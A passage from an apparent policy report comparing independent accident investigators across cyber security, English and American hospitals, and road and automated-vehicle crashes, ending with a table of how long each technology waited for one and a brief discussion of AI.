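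Neither subject was a hard test of voluntary cooperation. The Log4j volunteers had no shareholders to protect, and the companies that Lapsus$ attacked could present themselves as victims of a crime.

### What Microsoft told the board

The third review was a harder test because it concerned mistakes by one powerful company. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email that Microsoft stored for 22 organisations. Their targets included the US Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

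The hackers had obtained a digital signing key, which Microsoft's systems used to issue the electronic passes that let people into their accounts. Anyone with the key could forge a pass. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years earlier, but it had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after the manual process caused an outage. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open government and business accounts.

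The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid for a more expensive service that included detailed records of who had opened which messages, and its staff had written an alert for unusual activity. Customers with cheaper subscriptions lacked those records.

Microsoft cooperated fully, according to the board, which learned things the company had not told the public. In September 2023 Microsoft had published an explanation of the theft, saying that the key had probably escaped in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It later found no evidence of this and told the board so in November. But it did not correct the public explanation until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. The board also questioned other cloud companies and found that they used safeguards Microsoft lacked.

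The board published its report on 2 April 2024, less than eight months after announcing the review. It concluded that a series of avoidable errors had made the intrusion possible, and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft said that 16 of the report's 25 recommendations applied to it. In June the company's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the report identified.

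The board never established how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft did not know and no longer had the logs that might have shown it. A subpoena would not have helped, but a rule requiring companies to keep such logs might have.

### Dismissed during an investigation

In late 2024 the board began reviewing how a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had hacked nine American telecommunications companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, immediately ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. His memo cited a commitment to eliminating "misuse of resources". Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that this removed all the board's members from outside government.

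Huffman's memo covered every advisory committee in the department, so he may not have been trying to stop this particular review. He also invited former members to reapply, according to Gizmodo. But Bellovin, who had served on or worked with two of the department's other committees, called the dismissals political in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025). He predicted that the new committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear. The dismissed members never published a report on Salt Typhoon.

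### The boards compared

| | Chemical Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress, 1990 | Executive order, 2021 |
| Budget | Its own, from Congress: $14 million in fiscal 2026 | None of its own; CISA paid |
| Access to evidence | Subpoenas, entry to sites and, since 2020, compulsory accident reports | Whatever people agreed to provide |
| Conflicts of interest | Fewer, because members work for the board alone | Members' employers could be rivals of the company under review, or have made mistakes of their own |
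| How the government could end it | Congress would have to repeal the law or stop the money, though vacancies could also paralyse it | The department could dismiss the members by memo |

The Cyber Safety Review Board got its evidence from Microsoft in months without subpoena power, while the Chemical Safety Board, which could issue subpoenas, fought Transocean for years. The comparison is a little unfair, since Transocean faced criminal charges and large lawsuits over eleven deaths and an oil spill. Microsoft faced less legal risk and had more reason to cooperate, because it sells software to most of the federal government and security chiefs from several of its customers sat on the board.

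Supporters of the voluntary approach, including technology trade groups, argue that subpoenas would make companies less open. A company's lawyers, expecting a subpoena, may tell engineers to hand over only what it covers. Companies already often use legal privilege to keep their own reports on breaches secret. A subpoena would also have been little use for much of the Log4j review, because some of the people who knew most about the flaw lived abroad. These are decent arguments, but the NTSB can issue subpoenas and still gets most of its information by asking. A company may also be more willing to talk to an investigator who could compel it to.

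Homeland Security evidently came to the same view. In 2023 it asked Congress to write the board into law and give it a limited subpoena power, but Congress did neither. The Microsoft report may also have made the next company less willing to help, since Microsoft cooperated fully and received a humiliating verdict, but the board closed before it investigated another company.

The case for industry members seems stronger. Few people understand how a large cloud service issues its keys, and most of them work for cloud companies, at salaries a small federal agency could not match. Executives who defend networks would also know what to ask Microsoft and which of its answers to doubt. Vasquez (2025) described the board in Fortune as technical and non-partisan.

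Their employers nevertheless compete with the companies they review, sell to them or buy from them. The board had members step aside to deal with this. Heather Adkins of Google was its deputy chair, but Dmitri Alperovitch, who had co-founded a security company, filled that role for the Microsoft review. Stepping aside removes the most obvious bias, but it can remove the people who know most about the subject. Executives on the Cyber Safety Review Board also helped write its conclusions, which the NTSB's party system does not allow company experts to do.

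Officials on the board also had conflicts of interest, and theirs were harder to resolve. An executive can leave the room while colleagues discuss a competitor, but nearly every large attack on the government raises questions about the agencies that were supposed to prevent it.

The two boards differ most in how easily a president could get rid of them. Trump has asked Congress six times to stop funding the Chemical Safety Board, and it was still open in 2026. An acting secretary removed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board on his first day. In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a new review board for cyber and AI incidents, which Congress would this time create by law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

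## Hospitals

Hospitals are much older than railways or aircraft, but England had no national investigator for medical accidents until 2017, and the United States still has none. One reason may be that medical accidents are harder to recognize than plane crashes, which kill many healthy people at once. A medical error usually kills one person who was already ill, and the doctors may not be sure that the error caused the death.

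In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, estimated in its report *To Err Is Human* that errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. The institute scaled these figures up to the whole country from two studies, in which reviewers read thousands of patients' files from New York, Colorado and Utah, looking for harm that treatment had caused. Even the lower figure exceeded the number of Americans who died on the roads each year, though some doctors objected that many of the patients counted would have died soon anyway.

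The report cited aviation as an industry that had made itself much safer. It asked Congress for a patient safety centre and compulsory reporting of the most serious harm, but not for a medical equivalent of the NTSB.

In 2014, hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) mostly investigated their own accidents, and the government held a public inquiry after the occasional scandal. That year, two British specialists in patient safety, Carl Macrae and Charles Vincent, argued in *Learning from failure* that the NHS also needed a permanent, independent body, like those in transport, to investigate risks that ran through the whole system.

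### Six years without a law

In March 2015 a committee of MPs recommended an independent body to investigate accidents in healthcare, and the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, agreed that July. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) opened in April 2017. Its first chief investigator, Keith Conradi, had previously run the Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

The new branch, HSIB, was less independent than its model. Ministers put it inside the NHS Trust Development Authority, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet records. That authority oversaw many of the hospitals HSIB might investigate. HSIB also had no statute of its own, so it could not compel anyone to give evidence.

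In a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2021), an opposition member reminded ministers that a Commons committee had called for legislation in April 2016, a year before HSIB opened. The government introduced a bill in 2019, but it lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for a general election. Parliament then passed the *Health and Care Act 2022*, and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced HSIB on 1 October 2023.

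Hospitals have no useful date of first public use. Counting from the foundation of the NHS in 1948, England waited 69 years for an official accident investigator and 75 for an independent one. Counting from *To Err Is Human*, the waits were 18 and 24 years. (Earlier regulators had investigated some failing hospitals, but accident investigation was not their main job.)

### What the safe space protects

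HSSIB's investigators can enter premises, demand documents and require people to answer questions. The Act also bans passing on what the investigators collect, a protection commonly called a "safe space". *Safe spaces and the health services safety investigations body*, published in the journal of the MDU, an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, describes this protection as given in return for the investigators' powers.

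The ban covers any information, document, equipment or other item that HSSIB holds for its investigations, if it relates to a patient safety incident and is not already lawfully public. It applies even if HSSIB has not investigated the incident, so a nurse who describes a mistake to an investigator has the same protection if HSSIB decides to look into something else.

HSSIB may share protected material when it reasonably believes that an investigation requires it, for example by showing a document to an outside expert. It may also share material to warn somebody about a serious and continuing risk to safety. HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists a further exception for investigating or prosecuting offences. HSSIB may publish protected material in a final report if the benefit to patients' safety outweighs the risk of making people less willing to talk to investigators and care harder to improve.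 The report may not assess blame or liability, or whether a professional regulator should act against anyone.

Anyone else must apply to the High Court, which may order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh the same two harms. This test is close to the one for protected evidence in British transport investigations.

Anyone connected with HSSIB who knowingly or recklessly discloses protected material, and knows or suspects that the law prohibits the disclosure, commits a crime punishable by a fine. The offence also applies to former staff, and to outsiders who pass on material that HSSIB has shown them.

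The government originally wanted to exempt coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths in public, from the restrictions on access. Doctors' representatives objected that witnesses would hardly feel safe if a coroner could read their transcripts and then call them to an inquest. *MDU welcomes step forward for openness and learning in NHS* reports that both Houses eventually agreed that coroners should not routinely have access. A coroner must therefore apply to the High Court like anybody else.

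### The objection from families

Bereaved families can find all this infuriating. HSSIB may know why somebody died and be unable to tell the next of kin how it knows. Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, an article by a law firm that represents patients, describes a client who had asked for HSIB's documents shortly before Parliament passed the Act. The firm thought she had an arguable right to see them under data protection law, but that the Act now cast "a cloak of secrecy" over such material. (The ban took effect only in October 2023, with the new body.)

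The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who handles complaints that the NHS has not resolved, raised a related objection while the bill was before Parliament. He can normally demand any evidence he needs from a public body, but he would have to ask a judge for evidence held by HSSIB. He might therefore be unable to see the best evidence about a family's case, even after they had fought the hospital for years.

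The most convincing reply is that the ban applies only to what HSSIB holds. The hospital still has the patient's notes and must still tell the family when its care has caused serious harm. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, confirmed to MPs in June 2026 that other bodies can investigate the same events, as they can after a rail accident.

Benneyworth also argued that the safe space protects patients as well as staff. In evidence reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness* (2026), she said that some patients fear worse treatment if they complain, and that staff had lost their jobs after raising concerns. She had "no doubt" that the protection improved safety, and cited the record of air and rail investigators. That record is weaker evidence than she suggested, because flying became safer for many other reasons. Families can apply to the High Court, but few could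 afford to.

### Why nurses ticked a box they had been told to ignore

A health secretary ordered one of HSSIB's largest pieces of work, which examined mental health wards. The investigators found that all the staff on the wards were using scoring tools to predict whether a patient would self-harm, although national guidance tells them not to.

According to Benneyworth, staff gave HSSIB's investigators two reasons for ignoring the guidance. On some computer systems, they could not get past the first screen without ticking a risk assessment box. They also worried that if a patient died, a coroner would ask why they had not assessed the risk. No ward manager could have fixed either problem alone, since one involved the software and the other the coroners. Benneyworth said HSSIB had acted on both, but did not say whether staff had since stopped using the tools.

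The response to a recommendation is easier to trace in HSSIB's investigation of temporary staff. The investigators found that locum doctors and agency workers often felt less able than permanent colleagues to speak up about dangers to patients, and that black and other ethnic minority staff found it harder still. HSSIB made a recommendation to the National Guardian's Office, which supports NHS workers who raise concerns. Benneyworth said the office had since done "a lot of work" with temporary staff, but admitted that the NHS still had a huge way to go. She gave no measure of whether more temporary staff now speak up.

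HSSIB sends its recommendations only to national bodies. In spring 2026, for example, it reported that the law on mental health patients did not give emergency departments what they needed to look after people in crisis. Inspectors who visit emergency departments cannot change that law.

### America protects the reports but has no investigator

In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send its analysis of an error to a *patient safety organisation*, a federally listed body that studies such reports and advises hospitals. The law makes this material confidential and privileged, so a patient's lawyers generally cannot obtain it by subpoena or use it in court. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses material that identifies a patient or a provider can face a civil fine.

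A judge can release the material for a criminal trial after examining it in private, but only if it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical records, or other documents that the hospital keeps separately from its reports to the organisation. Hospitals and patients have fought over which documents the privilege covers. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the federal law to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep.

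Participation is voluntary, and hospitals choose which errors to report. A patient safety organisation cannot enter a hospital or summon a surgeon. If the same infusion pump kills patients in six states, several organisations might each learn of some of the deaths, but none has a duty to investigate the pump and publish its findings. American hospitals therefore got much of the secrecy that families in England object to, without the public investigation that is supposed to justify it.

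Nanette Barragán, a Democratic congresswoman from California, introduced bills for a National Patient Safety Board in 2022 and 2024, but Congress passed neither. The board, modeled partly on the NTSB, would have studied harm across the health system without punishing anyone.

Norway's approach is closer to England's. In 2019 it opened an independent commission for health and care services, which also leaves guilt and liability to others. Benneyworth told MPs that only a handful of investigators like hers exist, naming those in Norway and Finland, and said both countries had excellent safety. Both also have well-funded public health services, so it is hard to tell how much their investigators contributed.

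### The plan to give the investigator to the regulator

HSSIB had been open for less than two years when ministers decided to abolish it. They had asked Penny Dash, a doctor and health adviser, to review six organisations concerned with patient safety. In July 2025 she recommended moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects English hospitals, as a "discrete branch". She had found that too many bodies were producing an overwhelming number of recommendations, according to the ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *Report on patient safety across the Health and Care landscape in England* (2025). The government accepted all nine of her recommendations. Another would break up the work of the National Guardian, whose office had received HSSIB's recommendation on temporary staff.

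The government put the merger in a Health Bill introduced on 14 May 2026. Karin Smyth, the health minister, told MPs that isolation had made HSSIB less effective. Her department expected hospitals to pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator, and it promised to keep the safe space.

HSSIB agreed that the NHS received too many recommendations, and had published a report on how few led to action, but it did not think it was itself the cause. Benneyworth counted 39 HSSIB recommendations since 2023, none of them to hospitals. Three weeks later Caroline Johnson, the opposition's health spokeswoman, gave the total as 56 in the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026). Both totals are far below the 1,400 recommendations that she said public inquiries had issued in recent years.

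The regulator's own record was a more serious problem. Dash's earlier review had found that the CQC was letting people down, and Smyth promised to delay the transfer until it improved. Johnson asked Benneyworth what would happen if investigators traced an accident to poor regulation by the CQC. Benneyworth replied that it would be "very difficult" for a CQC directorate to comment on that. The Railway Inspectorate had faced the same conflict after the Tay Bridge collapsed, but here the government was proposing to create it deliberately.

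The CQC was also concerned about the conflict of interest. It told a Commons committee that it had yet to find an arrangement that would completely resolve it, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, said that CQC inspectors might apply to the High Court to use material that CQC investigators were bound to keep secret, so the CQC could end up arguing against itself. Benneyworth warned that the bill's wording could let anyone working at the CQC see protected material. She thought that even with tighter wording, a witness might draw conclusions from an investigator's CQC email address.

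Ministers would also have gained more control over what was investigated. The health secretary can already order HSSIB to investigate something, but has seldom done so. According to Johnson, the government expected in its impact assessment that the health secretary would choose the "vast majority" of the new unit's investigations.

HSSIB's public objections were fairly restrained, perhaps because the department behind the bill also sponsors HSSIB. Benneyworth suggested a compromise that would move the investigators into the CQC but let them have their own leadership, governance and name. Others were blunter. Macrae opposed the merger, and Hunt, by then co-chairing a cross-party group on patient safety, said it would weaken "the very independence that makes it credible". An MP quoted in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review* asked why ministers would go to the expense if the investigations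 would continue unchanged.

The government gave up the plan in October 2026, while the bill was in the House of Lords, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). On 22 October, the Department of Health and Social Care updated its description of the bill to include "preserving HSSIB's current status in legislation".

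HSSIB therefore remains separate from the regulator, with its safe space intact. It is less separate from the government, because the department that funds it is also responsible for the NHS. Having its own statute helped protect it. An acting secretary had emptied the American Cyber Safety Review Board by memo, but ministers needed a new law to close HSSIB, and the regulator, MPs and patient groups had time to object during the five months that Parliament spent on the bill.

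## Road traffic and automated cars

In August 1896 Bridget Driscoll became the first pedestrian in Britain to be killed by a car, when one giving demonstration rides at the Crystal Palace in London struck her. A coroner's jury called it an accident. In the 130 years since, Britain has set up independent investigators for ships, aircraft, trains and hospitals, but not for ordinary roads. In the United States, the NTSB has been able to investigate highway crashes since 1967, but it takes on only a few of them.

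### Why police and insurers got the job

The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018. That is about 100 a day, more than died in the collision over the Potomac. But the road deaths happened one or two at a time in thousands of places, and few made national news.

Nearly every crash also involved a driver who might be at fault. Police could look for an offence and insurers could decide who should pay without either asking why so many drivers made the same mistake at the same junction. Most of the deaths involved human error, as the NTSB told the senators, but so did most of the railway accidents that led to interlocking and automatic brakes.

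British police fill in a standard form, known as Stats19, after a crash that injures someone. Steve Cole of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents told MPs that these forms record "the legal culpability" rather than the cause, according to Clyde & Co's *Transport Committee Stage* (2026). For example, if a delivery driver was speeding because of an impossible schedule, the police might record only the speeding. Cole wanted the reporting rules for workplace accidents to cover crashes by people driving for work.

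### Britain's planned road investigator

Road safety charities and the heads of Britain's existing accident investigation branches asked for a road branch for about twenty years before ministers agreed to look into it. In 2018 the Department for Transport gave the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, £480,000 to find out whether there was a case for one. The department's *Deepening our understanding of road traffic collisions* records that the foundation's answer was an unequivocal "YES". The government announced the Road Safety Investigation Branch on 29 June 2022. The department's *Creation of a Road Safety Investigation Branch* (2022), an assessment dated the same day, put the branch's net cost at £61.3 million.

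Eighteen months later the government dropped the plan. In a letter of 9 January 2024, published by the Victims' Commissioner (2024), the roads minister said the department would investigate incidents involving automated vehicles but would not create a broader branch for now.

A new government revived the name in its road safety strategy of 7 January 2026, but gave the branch a different job. In *Road Safety Investigation Branch*, a written answer of 8 June, the minister Greenwood (2026) said the branch would use large datasets and data from connected vehicles to identify risks, but that the department had not yet decided how it would operate. A study of the options, commissioned the previous November, was due by the end of June. Highways Magazine reported that the branch would look at patterns of collisions instead of individual crashes, and that little had happened since January.

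There is a reasonable case for working from data, because investigators could visit only a tiny fraction of serious crash scenes. *UK's battle for safer roads is in deadlock*, by Jervis, reports that 31,853 people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in the year to June 2026. But if the new branch relies on police forms and never examines a crash itself, it will be closer to an incident database than to RAIB.

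### What Uber's car perceived in Tempe

The NTSB already had authority to investigate highway crashes, so automated cars did not need a new investigator. It had investigated a fatal 2016 crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The first death it investigated involving a car meant to drive itself occurred in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo running Uber's experimental software hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

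The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how much evidence the investigators had. Uber gave them data from the whole 39-minute drive on public roads, including the output of eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Another camera had filmed the operator. Volvo's control modules had separately recorded the last few seconds, so investigators could check Uber's figures for the car's movements. They had no second source for what the software perceived, and asked Uber to play back its records.

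| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
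| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path, too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely.

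The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Since hard braking couldn't, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

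The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo ran the test itself and assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

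### What the NTSB found about Uber and its regulators

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse. Police obtained records from streaming services showing that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

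The NTSB also put the operator's distraction first in its finding of probable cause, but then asked why nobody had noticed or prevented it. The previous autumn, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. Uber had no safety division. It could review recordings of its operators but rarely did, and investigators found no sign that it had ever checked this operator's. The board named Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs.

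Investigators also examined the median, where decorative brick paths looked like a place to cross, despite signs prohibiting it. The city replaced the bricks with rocks.

The board also listed the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. It criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, for merely inviting developers to submit reports on their own safety. Only 16 developers had submitted reports, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The board asked NHTSA to make the reports compulsory and evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March but left the reports voluntary.

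Uber changed much faster than the regulators did. NTSB staff told the company about problems as they found them. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, eleven months before the final report. By then it had put a second person back in each car, removed the one-second delay and reactivated Volvo's emergency braking.

### Tesla loses its place in an investigation

Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver. Tesla joined the investigation as a party under the NTSB's rules but soon published data from the crash without permission. On 6 April the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to explain the rules again, and Musk said that Tesla wanted to stay in the investigation.

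Around 10 April Tesla issued another statement, blaming the driver for not paying attention. Sumwalt removed the company from the investigation the next day. In his letter to Musk (NTSB, 2018), he wrote that the statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause. Fortune (2018) reported Tesla's claim that it had withdrawn by choice because it could not accept an agreement that stopped it from releasing information for more than a year.

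Tesla had a point about the delay, since a manufacturer may know within days of a danger that other drivers should hear about. But Tesla used its statement more to defend Autopilot than to warn drivers. When the NTSB finished its investigation in February 2020, it agreed that the driver had been distracted, probably by a game on his phone. It also found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Tesla did too little to make sure drivers were watching the road.

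The investigation continued after the board removed Tesla, because it could still subpoena evidence. Tesla kept cooperating as a party to two other NTSB investigations.

### Compulsory crash reports

The NTSB chooses which highway crashes to investigate, so it never investigates most crashes of automated cars. In June 2021 NHTSA began collecting reports on these crashes through Standing General Order 2021-01. The order covered fully automated systems and driver assistance such as Autopilot, if in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies had one day to report a crash that met certain conditions, such as involving a death, an injury needing hospital treatment or an air bag going off, and had to send an update after ten days. They reported minor crashes of automated cars monthly.

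NHTSA has since amended the order several times. The main changes took effect in June 2025. NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes to five days, and it stopped requiring reports of automated-car crashes that caused less than $1,000 of damage and of driver-assistance crashes in which the worst result was that a car needed towing.

The public sees only part of what companies file. One report from June 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes an SUV hitting a stationary car operated by Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. The published version hides the day and the street, and wrongly places Scottsdale, Arizona, in California.

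The order also applies only to crashes. In September 2025 a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta without hitting anyone. NHTSA learned of it from a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

### What Cruise left out

A reporting rule achieves little if the company leaves out the worst part of a crash, as Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

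Cruise staff met federal, state and city officials the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but those at the meetings did not mention it. They intended to rely on the video to show it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of the footage. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the dragging. Cruise's written report to NHTSA that day and the ten-day update also omitted the dragging.

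California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the full video. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

The fullest public account of these meetings came from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired. Its lawyers interviewed 88 people and reported in January 2024. They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone. Engineering consultants, also hired for Cruise, explained the technical failure. The report was critical of Cruise, but the company had chosen the investigators and could probably have kept their work secret under legal privilege. The NTSB did not open its own investigation.

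Later in 2024, California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. In November Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December. The fines were trivial for a company of that size, but without the reporting order prosecutors could not have charged Cruise with filing a false report.

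### The open Waymo investigations

The NTSB opened two investigations of Waymo in January 2026. The first concerns cars that passed school buses while children were getting on or off in Austin, Texas. The school district had counted about two dozen such incidents by then, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). None involved a collision, and Waymo said it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

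The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one incident in which the software's mistakes are hard to separate from people's. On 12 January an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car's system sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, which gives Waymo's comparison some support. But a fault in one Waymo car's software is likely to be in thousands of others.

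Waymo had already updated the software in 3,067 cars in a recall meant to fix the problem. The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, Talk1370 reported. On 6 November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

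The second investigation concerns a nine-year-old who ran into the road from behind a stopped car near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

The NTSB published preliminary facts on both cases on 3 March 2026 but had not issued a final report on either by early November. That is not unusually slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the Austin report to take 12 to 24 months.

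In both cases, Waymo is the only party that knows how its software works. The other parties are the school district in Austin and the police in Santa Monica. Neither can check Waymo's account the way rival companies check each other's after an air crash, so the NTSB's own specialists will have to check it.

### Britain's inspectors for automated cars

The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, lets the transport secretary appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Their main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risk of harm, and the Act says establishing blame or liability is not their purpose. They can enter premises and demand information. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

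These inspectors would do much the same job as RAIB's, but would perhaps be less independent of the regulator. The transport secretary would both appoint them and authorise the cars they investigate, whereas the rail regulator is separate from the transport secretary's office.

Britain has therefore legislated for investigators of self-driving cars, which hardly anyone there has ridden in, but no such investigator examines the crashes that kill roughly 1,700 people there a year. The choice has some logic, because when a car drives itself, the police may have no driver to blame, and other cars running the same software may soon make the same mistake in another city.

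## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

The cases so far include six independent investigation bodies in Britain and the United States, all of which became independent between 1967 and 2023. The table gives each wait in calendar years from the first widely noted death or disaster, because several technologies have no clear date of first public use. A plus sign marks a wait that was still running in December 2026.

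| Technology | First public use | First noted death or disaster | First official investigator | First independent body | What prompted the independent body | Years to official investigator | Years to independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American steamboats | 1807 | 1816 | 1852 | 1967 | Merger of transport agencies | 36 | 151 |
| British boilers on land | No clear date | 1803 | 1882 | None | – | 79 | 223+ |
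| British railways | 1830 | 1830 | 1840 | 2005 | Ladbroke Grove crash, 1999 | 10 | 175 |
| British steamships | 1812 | 1817 | 1846 | 1989 | *Herald of Free Enterprise*, 1987 | 29 | 172 |
| British aircraft | 1919 | 1910 | 1915 | 1972 | Regulation moved to a new authority | 5 | 62 |
| American aircraft | 1914 | 1908 | 1926 | 1967 | Merger of transport agencies | 18 | 59 |
| American chemical plants | No clear date | 1947 | 1971 | 1998 | Bhopal, 1984, then Lodi, 1995 | 24 | 51 |
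| American nuclear power | 1957 | 1979 | 1985 | None | – | 6 | 47+ |
| American finance | No clear date | 2008, the latest major crisis | No clear date | None | – | – | 18+ |
| American computer security | No clear date | 1988 | 2022 | None | – | 34 | 38+ |
| English hospitals | 1948 | 1999 | 2017 | 2023 | MPs' recommendation, 2015 | 18 | 24 |
| American hospitals | No clear date | 1999 | None | None | – | 27+ | 27+ |
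| British roads | By 1896 | 1896 | None | None | – | 130+ | 130+ |
| American automated cars | No clear date | 2018 | 1967 | 1967 | The NTSB already covered highways | 0 | 0 |
| General-purpose AI | 2022 | Disputed | No clear date | None | – | – | 4+, from first use |

The nuclear date of 1985 marks the regulator's first dedicated investigation team, though its staff had looked into accidents before then.

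The apparent fall in waiting times, from more than 150 years for steamboats to 24 for English hospitals, mostly reflects when each technology appeared. Independent bodies were rare before the 1960s, so older technologies waited a long time for one whatever their accident records. As late as 2001, van Vollenhoven noted that few countries had permanent independent investigators. The waiting times also leave out technologies that still have no independent investigator, such as nuclear power.

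Some countries took much longer than others to set up an independent investigator for the same technology. The Netherlands had one for railways in 1956, 49 years before Britain. *Flying is the safest way to travel* (Stoop and Kahan, 2005) describes how the Dutch investigator was created. From 1925 the Netherlands had a state committee with permanent members to investigate rail accidents, but it never met. After a series of crashes in the early 1950s, parliament set up a board of engineers, judges and experienced railway operators. The board looked at training, equipment and management, and left individual blame to the railway company and the government inspectorate.

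### Where to start counting for AI

ChatGPT, which introduced much of the public to general-purpose AI, was released in November 2022. Counting from then, AI has waited four years as of December 2026. Counting from Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe in 2018 gives eight years, although the NTSB did investigate that crash. Someone mainly worried about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, might count from the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and get five months. Counting from the 1956 workshop that launched the field gives 70 years, but hardly anyone outside a laboratory bore any risk from AI then.

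Four years seems the fairest figure, much less than the 24 years that English hospitals waited. The difference doesn't excuse a long delay, because legislators in 2026 can copy working models that didn't exist in 1840.

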